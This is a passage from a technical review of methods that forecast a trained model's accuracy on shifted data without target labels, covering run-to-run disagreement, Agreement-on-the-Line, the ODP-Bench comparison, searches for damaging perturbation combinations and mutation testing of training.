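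This method relies on the blend being close enough to the correct labels on the target data. That assumption fails if CLIP makes the same mistakes as the tested model or has learned little about the subject. The forecasts were off by 2.1 points on newly collected images for CIFAR-10, but by 12.4 points on handwritten digits, where the difference of confidences method was off by 2.0.

Li and colleagues' method had an average error of 6.53 points across 18 kinds of target data, compared with 8.45 for average thresholded confidence. The next-best method, which compares the distribution of predictions with the class shares in the source data, had an average error of 6.72, so the lead is negligible. Li and colleagues' method was the most accurate on six of the 18. When the researchers replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose to 8.10 points, so most of the improvement over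 average thresholded confidence depends on information from CLIP.

They also tried SigLIP, a similar model, as the reference model. The average error was 7.32 points when its scores were adjusted to match the tested model, but 5.65 with a fixed scale. The adjustment therefore doesn't always help, and the choice of reference model changes the average error by more than the method's lead over the next-best one.

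### Learning the effect of shift from other models

In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) forecast accuracy with a small trained network, MetaEvaluator, instead of a chosen formula. Its inputs are three measures of the distance between a model's internal features on its training data and on the target data. They trained it on many reference models whose accuracy they had measured on artificially shifted datasets. For each new model, they adjust only the 512 MetaEvaluator weights that describe that model.

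This method assumes that a given distance lowers the new model's accuracy on the new data by about as much as expected from the reference datasets. For image classifiers outside the reference pool, its average forecasting error was 3.76 points, compared with 17.49 for average thresholded confidence. For models that turn questions into database queries, its average error was 3.66 points.

The comparison is uneven because MetaEvaluator uses labelled shifted datasets and average thresholded confidence does not. MetaEvaluator needs no labels for the target data, but it adapts to each new model using that model's true accuracy on labelled reference datasets. A fairer baseline uses the same distances to find the most similar labelled datasets and averages the new model's accuracy on them. Its error for images was 9.74 points, so MetaEvaluator's training seems to help. MetaEvaluator's error rose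 from 3.06 to 7.47 points when the reference pool covered less than a quarter of the tested architectures instead of at least three quarters.

A relation learned on one kind of shift can also fail on another. Garg and colleagues fitted a line between difference of confidences and true accuracy, using target images with the same subgroups as in training, and applied it to new subgroups of living things. The line reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but average thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without such fitting.

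### When the data are faulty as well

All these methods can go wrong if the recorded data no longer describe the population correctly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software can't match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, which doesn't make them more likely to leave.

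Some invented numbers show the damage. Of 1,000 users, 100 are inactive and 60 of them leave, while 90 of the 900 active users leave. A model that predicts "leave" for every user with zero activity is right for 60 + 810 = 870 of them, or 87%. A fault then records zero activity for half the active users, while the real population stays the same. The share of users with zero activity rises from 10% to 55%. Importance weighting treats them all as inactive and forecasts

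0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 90% = 73.5%

But 450 of the 550 users with zero activity are really active, and only 45 of those leave. The true accuracy is (60 + 45 + 405)/1,000, or 51%.

To correct for the fault, Leest and colleagues first reproduce it on the labelled source data, for example by blanking a feature at the same rate and filling the gaps in the same way. They then reweight the source data to match the target population, using only features that the fault did not affect. In the example, putting zeros into the source data for half the active users would give the correct 51%.

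The method depends on software logs, or similar records, that identify the fault. It also assumes that users who look the same on the unaffected features are otherwise the same as before. The researchers tested it on real tabular data with simulated faults, using linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. The table shows the average error of the accuracy forecast, in points, when features were missing.

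| Data | No change from source accuracy | Importance weighting | Fault reproduced and population reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscribers | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The combined method was not always the best. For loan defaults with missing features, assuming no change gave a slightly better forecast of the F1 score. When Leest and colleagues combined four faults, errors were larger if the method accounted for only some of them.

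They also followed a model for the music service over twelve weeks with several simulated faults. The combined method was more accurate on average than importance weighting but missed a sharp drop in performance in the eighth week. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish the cause. It may have been concept drift, with users who looked the same as before becoming more likely to leave.

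## Forecasting accuracy from disagreement between repeated runs

Most of the methods in the previous section rely on the confidence of one trained model. A team that has trained its model more than once can also measure, without labels, how often two runs disagree on the target data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this disagreement rate is often close to the runs' error rate.

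Disagreement between two equally accurate networks can be anything from zero to twice their error rate, so it need not equal the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that the two match in networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that runs on the same dataset disagreed only slightly less than this, although they would be expected to share more mistakes and so disagree much less.

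### Why disagreement can equal error

Take a task with two classes, and consider the inputs that a fraction q of runs assign to the first class.

1. Two runs disagree if one picks the first class and the other picks the second. This can happen in two ways, each with probability q(1 − q), so the disagreement rate is 2q(1 − q).
2. Under class-wise calibration, a fraction q of these inputs belong to the first class. As in the earlier forecast of test-set noise, the expected error is then also 2q(1 − q).
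3. The two are equal for every value of q, so they are equal on average over all inputs.

The table applies this to two groups of inputs. In the last column, a shift has reduced the first class's share of the first group from 95% to 80%, while the runs' votes are unchanged.

| Inputs | Share choosing the first class (q) | Disagreement | Error if calibrated | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
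| First group, 80% of inputs | 0.95 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 23% |
| Second group, 20% of inputs | 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| All inputs | | 17.2% | 17.2% | 28% |

After the shift, the error in the first group is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23%, which brings the overall error to about 28%. Overall disagreement stays at 17.2%, so the forecast is almost 11 points too low. Training more runs would estimate the disagreement more precisely but would not close this gap.

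If a share p of the inputs really belongs to the first class, the error exceeds the disagreement by

(q − p)(2q − 1)

The difference is zero for any p when the runs split evenly, and it is largest when nearly all the runs agree on a wrong answer.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) simplifies the proof and shows that it also applies to a single network's probabilities. The disagreement rate is the error rate we would expect if the share of runs voting for each class were the probability that the class is correct. Disagreement is therefore another measure of confidence, and like the others it fails when the models are confidently wrong.

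### How close the two rates are in practice

Jiang and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks in each of four settings, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images per network.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Batch order | 33.5% | 30.2% |

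The last two rows show identical training runs, whose disagreement rate is about three points below their error. In a wider test with many hyperparameter settings and three image datasets, the error of such runs was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A disagreement rate of 20% would then mean an error between 20% and 26%. All these networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the ratio may differ for other kinds of training.

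In results from earlier sections, disagreement between runs was close to the error rate on CIFAR-10 but may have been well below it on ImageNet. Summers and Dinneen's small CIFAR-10 networks had an error of about 10% and disagreed on 10.7% of test images. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 pairs that Zhuang and colleagues trained disagreed on about 15% of images, while D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks had an error of 24%. If the two sets of networks were about equally accurate, disagreement would have understated the error by about nine points, even without data shift.

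One pair of runs usually gives a reasonable estimate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, disagreement had a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The number of unlabelled inputs matters less, since a disagreement rate of 17.2% measured on 2,000 inputs has a standard error of 0.8 points.

Jiang and colleagues also tested shifted data, using PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on the others. For pre-trained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Someone with only the unlabelled images could not have identified these exceptions.

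### Checking calibration requires labels

The same paper proves that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed a measure of calibration error. For identical runs on CIFAR-10, this limit was about 10 points, but the actual gap was about three.

Calculating the limit requires labels for the target data, which a team could use to measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal therefore call the approach circular, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the final version of their paper. The alternative is to assume that calibration on the source data carries over to the target data.

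Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 large image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They compared CIFAR-10 test images with CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it worsened as the researchers included inputs with more disagreement. The theory's guarantee is weakest when disagreement is high, which is also when a forecast matters most.

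Error nevertheless rose almost linearly with disagreement, offset by a roughly constant amount. The calibration theory doesn't explain this pattern, but the pattern suggests that disagreement could still be useful if labelled source data were used to correct for the offset.

### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that makes such a correction. Earlier work had found that, for many shifts, plotting models' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives nearly a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, plotting the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way usually gives almost the same line. Agreement is 100% minus the disagreement rate, so a team can find the line without target labels.

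The line is straightest on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Collect several networks trained for the same task on the source data.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the source data and on the target data, and convert both to the probit scale.
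3. Fit a straight line to these points, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
4. Convert each network's source accuracy to the probit scale, multiply it by a, add b and convert the result back to a percentage.

Here is an invented example with three networks:

| Pair | Source agreement | Target agreement | Source, probit | Target, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.1% | 69.1% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
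| A and C | 88.0% | 74.5% | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 93.3% | 82.9% | 1.50 | 0.95 |

The line through these points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.4. A source accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale, so the forecast is

0.9 × 1.28 − 0.4 = 0.75

which converts back to about 77%.

ALine-S uses a network's target agreement only to fit the line. A second version, ALine-D, also uses it to adjust that network's forecast. For each pair, the average target accuracy on the probit scale is

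target agreement + a × (average source accuracy − source agreement)

Suppose two networks with 90% source accuracy agree on 88% of the source data and on 76% of the target data, which is slightly more than the line predicts. The formula gives 0.706 + 0.9 × (1.282 − 1.175) = 0.802, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 79%. With at least three networks, there are enough pairs to solve for each network's accuracy separately.

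The method assumes that the slope and intercept are the same for agreement and accuracy. The two don't have to be equal, because the gap between them can be measured using the source labels.

### Shifts that break the line

Baek and colleagues tested more than 20 shifts with hundreds of networks. The table gives the average forecasting error in percentage points for six of the shifts. "Raw agreement" uses the agreement between two networks as the forecast of their accuracy.

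| Target data | R² for agreement | ALine-D | Average thresholded confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| iWildCam, animals at new camera sites | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
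| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

The linear relationship does not hold on the last two datasets. On Camelyon17, networks with the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, so no line could have forecast them well. The agreement points were also scattered, which a team could see without labels. Baek and colleagues count an R² of at least 0.95 as strong and 0.75 or less as weak, but they chose these thresholds only to sort their own results.

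ALine-D still did better than the other methods in the table on both datasets, and the paper concludes that it outperforms existing methods even without a linear trend. On iWildCam, however, plain average confidence had an error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.0 for ALine-D.

The forecast can be wrong even when the agreement points form a straight line. On CIFAR-10.2, both sets of points were almost perfectly straight, but the slope was 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy. For a network with 90% source accuracy, the agreement line forecasts about 80%, while the accuracy line gives about 76%. The check without labels would not have detected this error, and it would also miss concept drift, which can leave every agreement rate unchanged.

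Repeated runs of one configuration work poorly for fitting the line. Their accuracies and agreement rates are nearly the same, so the points bunch together and the slope is very uncertain. Baek and colleagues got a wider range of points from a single run by saving checkpoints during training. Forecasts from those checkpoints had average errors of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, another newly collected set, and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 for forecasts from independently trained networks. Fewer than 15 independent networks were often enough for good forecasts. Mixing architectures helped on two CIFAR-10 shifts but not on the satellite images.

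### Fine-tuned foundation models

Copies of a foundation model start from the same pre-trained weights, and light fine-tuning may leave them too similar for their disagreement to be informative. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that random initial weights in the linear head, the new final layer that turns the model's features into class scores, were an especially important source of randomness for making the agreement line match the accuracy line. Varying only the batch order could therefore give a misleading forecast, even though Summers and Dinneen had found the sources of randomness interchangeable for networks trained from scratch.

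The paper also found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features can follow the pattern. Baek and colleagues had found matching slopes only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests or nearest neighbours. Good features may therefore matter more than the type of classifier.

Different kinds of pre-training can put image models on different accuracy lines, and a team should not fit one line to all the models when that happens. But the language models in the 2024 paper, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, all followed the same line. For question answering, Baek and colleagues measured agreement by scoring one model's answers against another's. For 99 models trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews, the average forecasting error was 2.8 F1 points.

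Free-form answers are harder to compare because two correct answers may use different words. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through a second language model and measure how unlikely the text is under that model, or how uncertain the model's predictions are. This takes one pass, and the second model doesn't need to write an answer. The method is meant to catch individual errors that the first model makes with high confidence. It would still miss errors that both models share.

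### Ten methods on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten forecasting methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text. The shifts include artificial damage, new styles and backgrounds, other cameras and hospitals, later dates and different groups of people. The models include 109 public ImageNet classifiers, along with networks the researchers trained with various architectures, pre-trained weights and seeds.

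The benchmark scores each method by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the true accuracies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A score of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers call a method effective on a dataset if its score is above 0.7. The table below shows each method's average published score across the datasets and the number of datasets on which it was effective.

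| Method | What it measures | Average ρ | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of predictions above a confidence threshold | 0.68 | 19 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement between models | 0.67 | 20 |
| COTT | COT (below) with a threshold | 0.59 | 18 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Whether predictions survive small changes to an image | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
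| Dispersion score | How well the model's features separate the predicted classes | 0.47 | 7 |
| Nuclear norm | Confidence and variety of predictions | 0.46 | 7 |
| COT | Distance between target predictions and source labels | 0.36 | 7 |
| MaNo | Overall size of the table of predictions | 0.34 | 4 |
| Difference of confidences | Fall in average confidence | 0.26 | 5 |
| Meta-distribution energy | An energy score based on the model's outputs | −0.34 | 0 |

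Four methods clearly perform best, and they use quite different information. The energy score ranked the models in roughly reverse order on 23 datasets. Reversing its ranking would help on those datasets, but without labels a team couldn't tell whether its own data resembled them or the other six.

The results depend heavily on the shift:

| Target data | Agreement-on-the-line | Average thresholded confidence | Methods above 0.7 |
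|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, damaged images | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.932 | 0.970 | 9 |
| RxRx1, cells from new laboratory batches | 0.979 | 0.983 | 6 |
| iWildCam, new camera sites | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| TerraInc, new camera sites | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, a new hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |
| CheXpert, women with disease | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |

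Artificial damage is one of the easiest shifts and the one earlier studies used most, so their results probably made the methods look more reliable than they are. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, choosing the model with the highest agreement-based forecast would have been worse on average than choosing at random.

CelebA shows how this kind of failure can arise. In its training data, blond people are mostly women and dark-haired people are mostly men, so networks learn to use sex as a shortcut and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Runs that learn the same shortcut also agree with one another, so neither confidence nor agreement reveals the error. Yu and colleagues also treated each class in PACS as a separate target group, without such a shortcut. Five methods suited to this test worked about as well as usual, which shows that a small or unusual subgroup is not enough to cause the failure.

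On PACS, agreement ranked models most accurately when they had ordinary pre-training on labelled images, while the other three leading methods did so when the models started from CLIP's weights. Most methods, including agreement, scored lower with ViT-B/16, a large vision network, than with ResNet-50. That comparison covers only two architectures, so it is weak evidence about larger models in general.

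### A good ranking can have the wrong level

Agreement-on-the-line ranked the RxRx1 models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.979, even though calibration failed on that dataset. The calibration error was much lower on ImageNet-R, but the correlation was also slightly lower, at 0.926. Yu and colleagues conclude that agreement can be effective without calibration. This is true for ranking models, but the equality of disagreement and error concerns the accuracy figure itself.

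Rank correlation ignores how far forecasts are from the true accuracies. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and a method forecasts 60%, 62% and 64%. The order is right, so the rank correlation ρ is 1, but the forecasts are 10, 13 and 16 points too low. A team that requires at least 75% accuracy would reject all three models, although two of them qualify.

Baek and colleagues measured the error in estimated accuracy on RxRx1 with a different set of models. Raw agreement was off by an average of 8.7 points, while ALine-D, which uses source labels to correct the estimate, was off by 0.3. It would not have been possible to tell from the benchmark's correlation of 0.979 whether such a correction was needed.

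Part of a high ranking score may also come from the source labels. If the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks models in the same order as their source accuracy, so its ranking adds no new information. ODP-Bench does not include source accuracy among its ten methods, so it is hard to tell how much the target data contributed.

When training runs differ only in their random seed, their accuracy is usually easier to forecast than their ranking. If three runs have accuracies of 75.8%, 75.9% and 76.0%, forecasts of 76.0%, 75.9% and 75.8% are off by at most 0.2 points, but the rank correlation ρ is −1. These forecasts are accurate enough for a release decision, and the ranking hardly matters. ODP-Bench compares models whose accuracies often differ by many points, so its scores don't show whether a method could pick the best of several seeds.

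Even a good overall ranking may not identify the best model. For one pair of new backgrounds in NICO++, average thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.952 over all the models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest.

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models on data from new hospitals without using labels from those hospitals. Its method trains extra classifiers under opposing assumptions about the missing labels and measures how much they differ. The best rank correlation was 0.943, which for six models means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose among the six, but it would still need an estimate of the best model's accuracy to know whether that model was accurate enough for its patients.

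## Searching for damaging combinations of data and configuration

The forecasts in the last two sections start from trained models and a given set of target data. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, Zhang and colleagues proposed looking for problems earlier, by searching many possible changes to the data and configuration for the combination that changes a network's performance most.

### Five applications

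The article begins with five applications in which a single change affected performance. Two rows of the table use root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of forecasting error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Application | What changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs of waste | A small share of wrong training labels | Accuracy fell by 4.89% |
| Traffic forecasting | Training on November to February or on March to June | Large difference in RMSE, plotted only |
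| Water-quality forecasting | Test data unlike the training data | Higher error, plotted only |
| Wind-speed forecasting | Kaiming or Xavier initial weights | RMSE differed by about 0.65 |
| Diagnosing irregular heartbeats | Random seed, over 30 runs | Average differences of "over 10%" |

Only the heartbeat case consists of identical training runs. The first three cases change the data, and the wind-speed case changes how the weights are initialized. Kaiming and Xavier are rules that set the size of the random initial weights. In a layer with as many inputs as outputs, Kaiming's weights have twice the variance of Xavier's. The gap of 0.65 may show which rule suits this network, but it doesn't show how much the error would vary between runs that use the same rule.

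The heartbeat figure is ambiguous. If two runs typically differed by 10 points, the standard deviation would be about 9 points for normally distributed accuracies, or about 60 times what Jordan measured on CIFAR-10. If 10 points was the gap between the best and worst of the 30 runs, the standard deviation would be about 2.4 points.

### Ten factors and one score

Zhang and colleagues list ten factors that a search could vary, and leave the list open for more:

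| Target | Factors |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Adversarial attack, data unlike the training set |
| Labels | Deliberately flipped labels, random label noise |
| Model | Altered weights, altered biases, altered convolutional layers, altered fully connected layers, number of processor threads, random seed |

They call a network robust if a small enough change to any of these leaves its predictions correct. That definition doesn't work for seeds, because no change of seed is small. Seeds 1 and 2 produce runs that differ as much as those from seeds 1 and 1,000.

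To measure damage, the article uses a score called the cumulative confidence decision boundary:

score = average of (probability of the correct class − probability of the predicted class)

If a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.2 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", that photograph contributes 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 to the score. The score is never positive. A correct prediction contributes 0 whether the network was 51% or 99% confident, because the predicted and true classes are then the same.

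For wrong predictions, a lower score indicates greater confidence, which contradicts the article's claim that it indicates greater uncertainty. A hesitant mistake barely lowers the score, while a confident one lowers it by nearly 1. The score can also rank networks in the wrong order. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs by an average margin of 0.9 scores −0.09, while one that is wrong on 30% by an average margin of 0.2 gets a better score of −0.06, despite making three times as many errors.

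The search looks for the perturbation that maximises

|score after the perturbation − score before it|

Using the absolute change in score counts an improvement the same as damage of equal size. From a starting score of −0.10, a rise to −0.04 would rank above a fall to −0.15 because the change is larger. The article's evolutionary search, however, keeps the candidate with the lower score, which is inconsistent with ranking by absolute change. Maximising the fall in accuracy would avoid both problems and match the limits that a release team sets.

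### Two perturbations at once

The article's main evidence that factors interact is an experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a baseline accuracy of 77.24%. The experiment tested all eight combinations of three perturbations: an adversarial attack that shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, wrong labels for 20% of the training images, and random changes to a matrix of weights.

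The attack alone lowered accuracy by 30.72%, the weight changes alone by 34.75%, and the two together by 57.79%. The separate drops add up to 65.47%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of a combination can't be inferred from its parts.

But adding the two drops in accuracy gives a poor forecast to test against, because it counts an image twice if the attack and the weight changes would each spoil its prediction. If the two act independently, multiplying the fractions of correct predictions that survive each one avoids this. The attack leaves 46.52/77.24 = 60.2% of the baseline accuracy and the weight changes leave 55.0%, so together they should leave 33.1%. That is an accuracy of 25.6%, a drop of about 51.7 points.

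This calculation reads the drops as percentage points, as the article's own addition seems to do. If they are percentages of the baseline, the results change:

| Accuracy with both perturbations | Drops in points | Drops in per cent of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by adding the drops | 11.8% | 26.7% |
| Forecast by multiplying what is left | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| Measured | 19.5% | 32.6% |

On either reading, the combination did less damage than the additive forecast predicts and more than the multiplicative one, so whether the two perturbations weaken or strengthen each other depends on which forecast is used. If the drops are percentages, the multiplicative forecast is off by only 2.3 points, which could be variation between random seeds.

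Chance accuracy also matters because guessing among ten classes gives 10%, which leaves little room for two large drops to add up. If only the accuracy above 10% shrinks, multiplying the fractions gives about 28% on the first reading, and the measured result is about 8 points lower. However, an adversarial attack can push a network's accuracy below 10%.

The article also reports that the other two perturbations did slightly less damage with the wrong labels added than without them. It calls this neutralisation, but each combination was run only once, so such a small, unexpected difference could easily come from the seed. The experiment also included no new hospital, new season or change of seed, so it is weak evidence about ordinary retraining.

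### Four ways to search

For N factors with T settings each, Zhang and colleagues count 2^(T×N) combinations. This includes every subset of the settings, even impossible ones such as having both 10% and 20% wrong labels. If each factor is either left alone or given one of its T settings, there are (T + 1)^N combinations. For ten factors with three settings each, that is about one million instead of one billion. The formulas agree only when each factor has a single setting, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

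A million training runs is still impossible, so the article describes four strategies for testing fewer.

An evolutionary search keeps a group of candidate combinations and builds new ones from the differences between them. If three candidates have 10%, 30% and 20% wrong labels, a new one might have 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 15%. The search then mixes the new settings with those of an existing candidate, trains a network and keeps the candidate with the lower score. The article's formula, with its example rate of 0.9, keeps each old setting 90% of the time. With ten settings, about 35% of the new candidates would be copies of old ones. Subtraction also makes no sense for seeds or layer types.

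In reinforcement learning, a program changes one setting at a time, receives a reward based on how much the score changed, and gradually learns which changes to try next. Each step requires training a new network, and such programs usually need many steps, so this seems worthwhile only if the learned rule also works for other networks.

Sequential model-based optimisation fits a fast statistical model to the results of combinations already tested, then uses it to predict results for the rest. It next tests a combination that is predicted to be damaging or whose prediction is very uncertain. This method is probably the best match for evaluations that take hours, and the statistical model can account for seed noise.

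The last strategy, which the article calls geometric learning, repeatedly divides the candidates into two groups, tests one representative of each and discards the less promising group. Starting from 1,000 candidates, it needs about ten rounds and 20 training runs.

### One round of divide and prune

Suppose a team has eight candidates, each combining wrong labels with shorter or longer training than usual. The team doesn't know how much each one lowers accuracy. The table gives the true falls in percentage points, using invented numbers.

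| Wrong labels | 20 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 | 3 |
| 20% | 8 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 12 |

The first round has three steps:

1. Divide the candidates by training length, which gives two groups of four.
2. Train one representative of each group. With 5% wrong labels, accuracy falls by 6 points after 20 epochs and by 1 point after 500.
3. Keep the group with the larger fall and discard the 500-epoch group.

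The search has discarded the worst combination, which causes a fall of 12 points, without testing it. The largest fall that later rounds can find is 9 points. Testing representatives failed here because the factors interact. Short training does more harm when few labels are wrong, while long training does more harm when many are, because the network has time to memorise the wrong labels.

Dividing first by the share of wrong labels could have kept the worst combination. So divide and prune is reliable when similar candidates do similar damage, but it is least reliable for finding the unusual combinations that the search is meant to find.

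### Telling damage from seed noise

Zhang and colleagues report no results for any of the four searches. The abstract of their journal version, published in November 2023, still presents a framework without mentioning search results. A useful first test would compare each strategy with random choice, using the same number of training runs for each.

Seed noise could make all four fail. If two representatives truly differ by one point and each run has a standard deviation of one point, comparing single runs picks the wrong group 24% of the time. Over ten such rounds, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 6%. Averaging five runs of each representative raises that chance to about 56%, but the search then needs 100 training runs instead of 20.

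Using the same seed for the original and the perturbed run does little to reduce the noise, because the two runs soon diverge, as in the one-bit experiment.

Searching for the most damaging combination exaggerates the damage it does. If 100 combinations had no effect and each were run once, the worst run would still fall about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The team should therefore retrain the few worst candidates with new seeds and estimate the damage from the new runs alone.

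Measuring an interaction takes four accuracies: with both changes, with each one alone and with neither. The interaction is

both − first only − second only + neither

With R runs of each combination and a standard deviation of s in every group, the interaction's standard error is 2s/√R. Bui and colleagues trained two architectures with ten seeds at each level of label noise. ResNet-32 was 0.3 points more accurate than ResNet-18 with 20% wrong labels but 2.8 points less accurate with 80%. The interaction is therefore 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.8, which is clear evidence that the noise level affects which architecture is better. With one seed each, the standard error would have been 2.4 points and the same result would have been inconclusive.

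Partial training can free up compute for the extra runs. A team could train 64 candidates for 10 epochs, the 16 most damaging for 40, and the four most damaging of those for 160. Even if every run starts from scratch, this takes 1,920 epochs, compared with 10,240 to train all 64 fully. DEHB, an evolutionary method that Zhang and colleagues cite, uses a similar idea.

Short runs can rank candidates wrongly, because accuracy varies more between seeds early in training and the harm from memorised labels may not have appeared yet. A sensible precaution is to train a few randomly chosen candidates to the end and check whether the early ranking holds.

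Some factors can be varied without training more networks. For example, a team that trains with three levels of label noise and five seeds per level has 15 networks. Testing all of them on 50 kinds of image corruption covers 150 combinations of label noise and corruption, with five runs each.

### Mutation testing of training

Mutation testing is a related technique in which software engineers deliberately put faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this technique to training and offers 24 kinds of fault. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts these into eight groups, which include training data, hyperparameters, initial weights, loss function and optimiser.

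To account for randomness in training, DeepCrime by default trains the original network and each faulty version 20 times, according to *DeepMetis* (2021). Comparing a single pair of networks would prove little, because two networks trained without any fault can also give different answers, as *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) points out.

DeepCrime counts a fault as detected if the accuracies differ with a p-value below 0.05 and the means are at least half a standard deviation apart. With 20 runs per group, a p-value that low requires a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so the second condition is redundant.

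In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) tested how consistent this rule is. They trained 200 networks of each version on handwritten digits and repeatedly drew 20 healthy and 20 altered networks.

| Training data removed | How often the rule detected a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
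| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the first row is close to the 5% of false alarms that the p-value threshold allows. The middle rows show that 20 runs are too few to detect small effects reliably. The rule detected the removal of 9.29% of the data in DeepCrime's published runs but missed the removal of 12.38%. Tambon and colleagues therefore resample the trained networks many times and report the probability of detection instead of a yes or no. This shows the uncertainty, but resampling the same networks can't replace training more of them.

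A detectable fall in accuracy may also be too small to matter. The healthy digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, so the rule could detect a fall of about 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000. The size of the fall is more useful for a release decision than whether the rule detects it.

The main obstacle is computing time. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on LeNet-5 in which DeepCrime took more than 123 hours, while a tool that alters already trained networks took less than 49 minutes. *MuFF* (2025) also alters trained networks and keeps DeepCrime's statistical rule.

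Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, select faults that are realistic and hard to detect, which reduced the number of faulty versions by up to 55.6%. Their measure counts how often the original network classifies an input correctly and the faulty one doesn't, but this also happens between identical runs. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, where pairs disagreed on about 10.6% of images, up to 5% of the images would seem to expose a fault in an unaltered network. Subtracting the rate for pairs of unaltered networks would correct for this.

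TensorMutation predicts how a training fault would change the weights, so it needs no retraining for each new network. Ahmed and colleagues collected 25,252 pairs of original and faulty networks from 71 training programs, and held out the pairs from nine of the programs for testing. On 12 real faults, trained networks altered by TensorMutation behaved more like the faulty programs than those altered by an existing tool. But they were not significantly better than networks given random weight changes of the same size, so the evidence that TensorMutation predicts the right direction of change is still weak.

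Some of this research also combines faults. Ahmed and Makedonski describe earlier work by Li and colleagues in which certain pairs of faults could replace several single faults. Li and colleagues wanted to run fewer tests, so their work doesn't show which pairs do the most damage.

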